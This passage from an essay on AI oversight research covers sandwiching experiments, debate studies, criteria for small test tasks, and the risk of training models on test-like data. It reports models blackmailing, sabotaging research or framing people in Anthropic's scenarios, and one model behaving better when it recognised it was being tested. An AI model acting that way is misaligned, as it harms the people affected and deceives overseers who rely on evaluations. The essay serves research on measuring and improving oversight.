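2. People who are fluent in one language and barely know the other try to train a model to the same standard. They can have models explain difficult phrases, split the work among many people, or use any other technique that doesn't depend on knowing both languages.
3. The researchers compare the two models. If the second is nearly as good as the first, the technique has made up for most of what its users didn't know.

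The bilingual group has to stay out of the second stage, because any help from experts would make the technique look more effective than it would be once no human expert could match the model. A commenter insisted on this exclusion, and Cotra agreed that the post should have emphasised it more.

Sandwiching is still a scaled-down test, but it scales down the supervisors' knowledge, to a level where other people can check the result. The model stays large and the task useful, whereas a gridworld shrinks the environment and usually the agent too.

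Readers disagreed about whether sandwiching would be too hard or too easy. One compared it to a business owner working with a lawyer on a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and centuries of practice haven't produced a reliable way for the two to do as well as an owner who knows both. Another commenter worried that ordinary training might solve many of the proposed problems, since a developer who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 could simply train it on examples of that advice. A third pointed out that people largely agree on how to judge medical advice, so success there wouldn't show how to handle questions where they disagree about what a good answer is.

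*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) reported an early experiment based on this idea. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from exams in specialist subjects and others about long stories that they had too little time to read properly. When they could chat with a language-model assistant that was often wrong, they did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone, though not as well as experts. The paper described chatting as a trivial baseline strategy, so the experiment was better evidence that researchers could measure progress in this way than that anyone had found a good method of oversight.

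Elasky and colleagues describe later work in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, debate succeeded most often, but success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger.

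Sandwiching gets harder to arrange as models improve, because fewer tasks have human experts who are clearly better than the model. Cotra foresaw this and guessed that techniques that had worked across many subjects and skill levels would probably continue to work slightly beyond the level of the best humans. This assumption is plausible for small steps, but sandwiching can't test it. Elasky and colleagues avoided the need for experts by using programs and puzzles that a computer can mark, but this excluded fuzzy tasks.

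### Six tests for a small task

A sandwiching study can still use a weak comparison or a hand-picked task. Six tests help show how much any small task can prove.

A strong baseline is what someone would sensibly use if the new method didn't exist. For medical advice, one of Cotra's commenters suggested the average family doctor, the person most people would otherwise ask. The choice of baseline matters a great deal when researchers report an improvement. Chen and colleagues measure improvement as the fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that a method closes. DeepMind's researchers used a similar measure for debate training.

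Debate scored 95.3% on handwritten digits in the 2026 rerun. A judge who saw one random set of cells scored 60.6%, and debate closed 88% of the gap between that score and 100%. It closed only 28% of the gap when the baseline was the unskilled adviser, who scored 93.5%.

Researchers should also fix their tasks in advance or draw them at random from a stated set, and then report every result, so that unreported failures can't make a narrow method look general. Random sampling also lets them estimate how often the method fails across the whole set, which they can't do from a single success on a task somebody picked. The estimate is imprecise if the sample is small. For example, a method that succeeds on all 20 randomly drawn tasks could still fail on about one task in seven across the set, at 95% confidence.

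Someone should then try to make the method fail. The physics debaters did this by choosing questions on which debate failed. If debate started to work, Barnes and colleagues planned to run more debates, pick harder questions, bring in outsiders to attack the rules and offer a bounty for breaking them. A success is stronger evidence when competent attackers with enough time have tried hard to prevent it. Redwood's injury filter looked much less safe after one team member spent 40 minutes attacking it with an improved tool.

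A task also needs room for improvement. Suppose judges are already right 95% of the time and a new method halves their errors, raising their accuracy to 97.5%. With 100 questions in each condition, chance alone would often produce a difference that large, so a very good method could look useless. A task can also be too hard, if neither the model nor its critic has anything useful to tell the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the available benchmarks were either nearly solved or unreliably marked. They used a set of logic puzzles on which one debater solved 62.5% alone and its judge solved 12.5%, so the judge had plenty of room to improve.

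The judges should resemble the people who will use the method in practice, with similar gaps in knowledge, similar time limits and similar familiarity with the other side's tricks. But researchers must measure success separately from those judges' verdicts, using experts or a hidden answer key, for example. One of Cotra's commenters warned that a project scored entirely by human feedback will tend to produce things that look good to people without being good.

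The last test is a written prediction of what should carry over, made before anyone tries the harder task. It should name a result that would count against the method. Barnes and colleagues did this when they said a negative result might be a question together with a dishonest strategy that reliably won. Elasky and colleagues' conditions for debate are that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. These can also serve as a prediction, because a developer can measure both beforehand.

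Writing down a prediction can also reveal which test is missing. For example, anyone who had predicted how the gridworld results would carry over to SafeLife would have noticed that the game had no off-switch.

The backflip and the digit game meet these tests unevenly:

| Test | Backflip | Digit game |
|---|---|---|
| Strong baseline | Partly: one hand-written reward, compared by the researchers themselves | No: random pixels, with no single adviser |
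| Tasks fixed in advance or sampled | Unknown: nothing on record about other tricks the team may have tried | Partly: a standard set of pictures, but a game chosen for its simplicity |
| Search for failures | None reported for the flip | Yes, within the game: a near-perfect liar could try every wrong digit |
| Room for improvement | Yes, but no score to measure it | Yes: 59.4% with six random pixels |
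| Judges like those in real use | Partly: a person, but one who knew the method and could see the whole robot | No: a small network that never learned how the players behaved |
| Written prediction | None for harder tasks | A general claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, with no threshold for failure |

These gaps matter mainly when someone uses the result to argue that the method will work elsewhere. The digit game's best feature is its search for failures, which was easy to do only because the task was small.

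### When the training resembles the test

A developer can undo most of these precautions by training a model on cases very similar to the test. Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the best-documented example, began partly as a demonstration for outsiders. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, a member of the company's alignment team said the aim was results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. Anthropic then used the same scenario to measure whether its training was improving.

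Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to reduce this misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. Their test averaged three scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They chose a model whose initial training predated the blackmail study, so it couldn't have read about the scenario. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

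| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the model also reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

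In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, whereas in the test the model had to act. Even so, training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like situations, and it used about 1/28 as much text.

The more important difference appeared in separate automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on situations like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. On the original test alone, the two approaches would have looked equally good. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like situations risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

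The quality of the reasoning in the training data mattered at least as much as the kind of situation it covered. The researchers had a model rewrite the advice to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. Without this step, the rate on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The test-like answers didn't go through the same rewriting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of a different kind of situation. It therefore doesn't show that training data should simply be as different from the test as possible.

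Other results support the idea that principles generalise better than examples of good behaviour. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods work. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models from one company, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward.

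These findings make it harder to interpret the near-zero blackmail rates that Anthropic has reported since September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that month, was one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on situations like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the scenario, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 had also become better at recognising tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers altered the model's internal state to make it less aware of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could have been higher. Small artificial tasks may be especially vulnerable to this problem because they often look like tests.

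The problem persists. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This makes it harder to tell whether a model behaved well because of its values or because it recognised a test.

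Even so, training against benchmarks doesn't always produce such narrow results. Chen and colleagues' agents repeatedly adjusted their methods to improve benchmark scores. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer automated audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks.

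The result may have been better because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations. A trick that works on one test is less likely to work on three with different designs, but Chen and colleagues would have to compare one benchmark with several to confirm that this made the difference. The study also covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure. It did not test the case that scalable oversight is meant for, where nobody has a reliable answer key.
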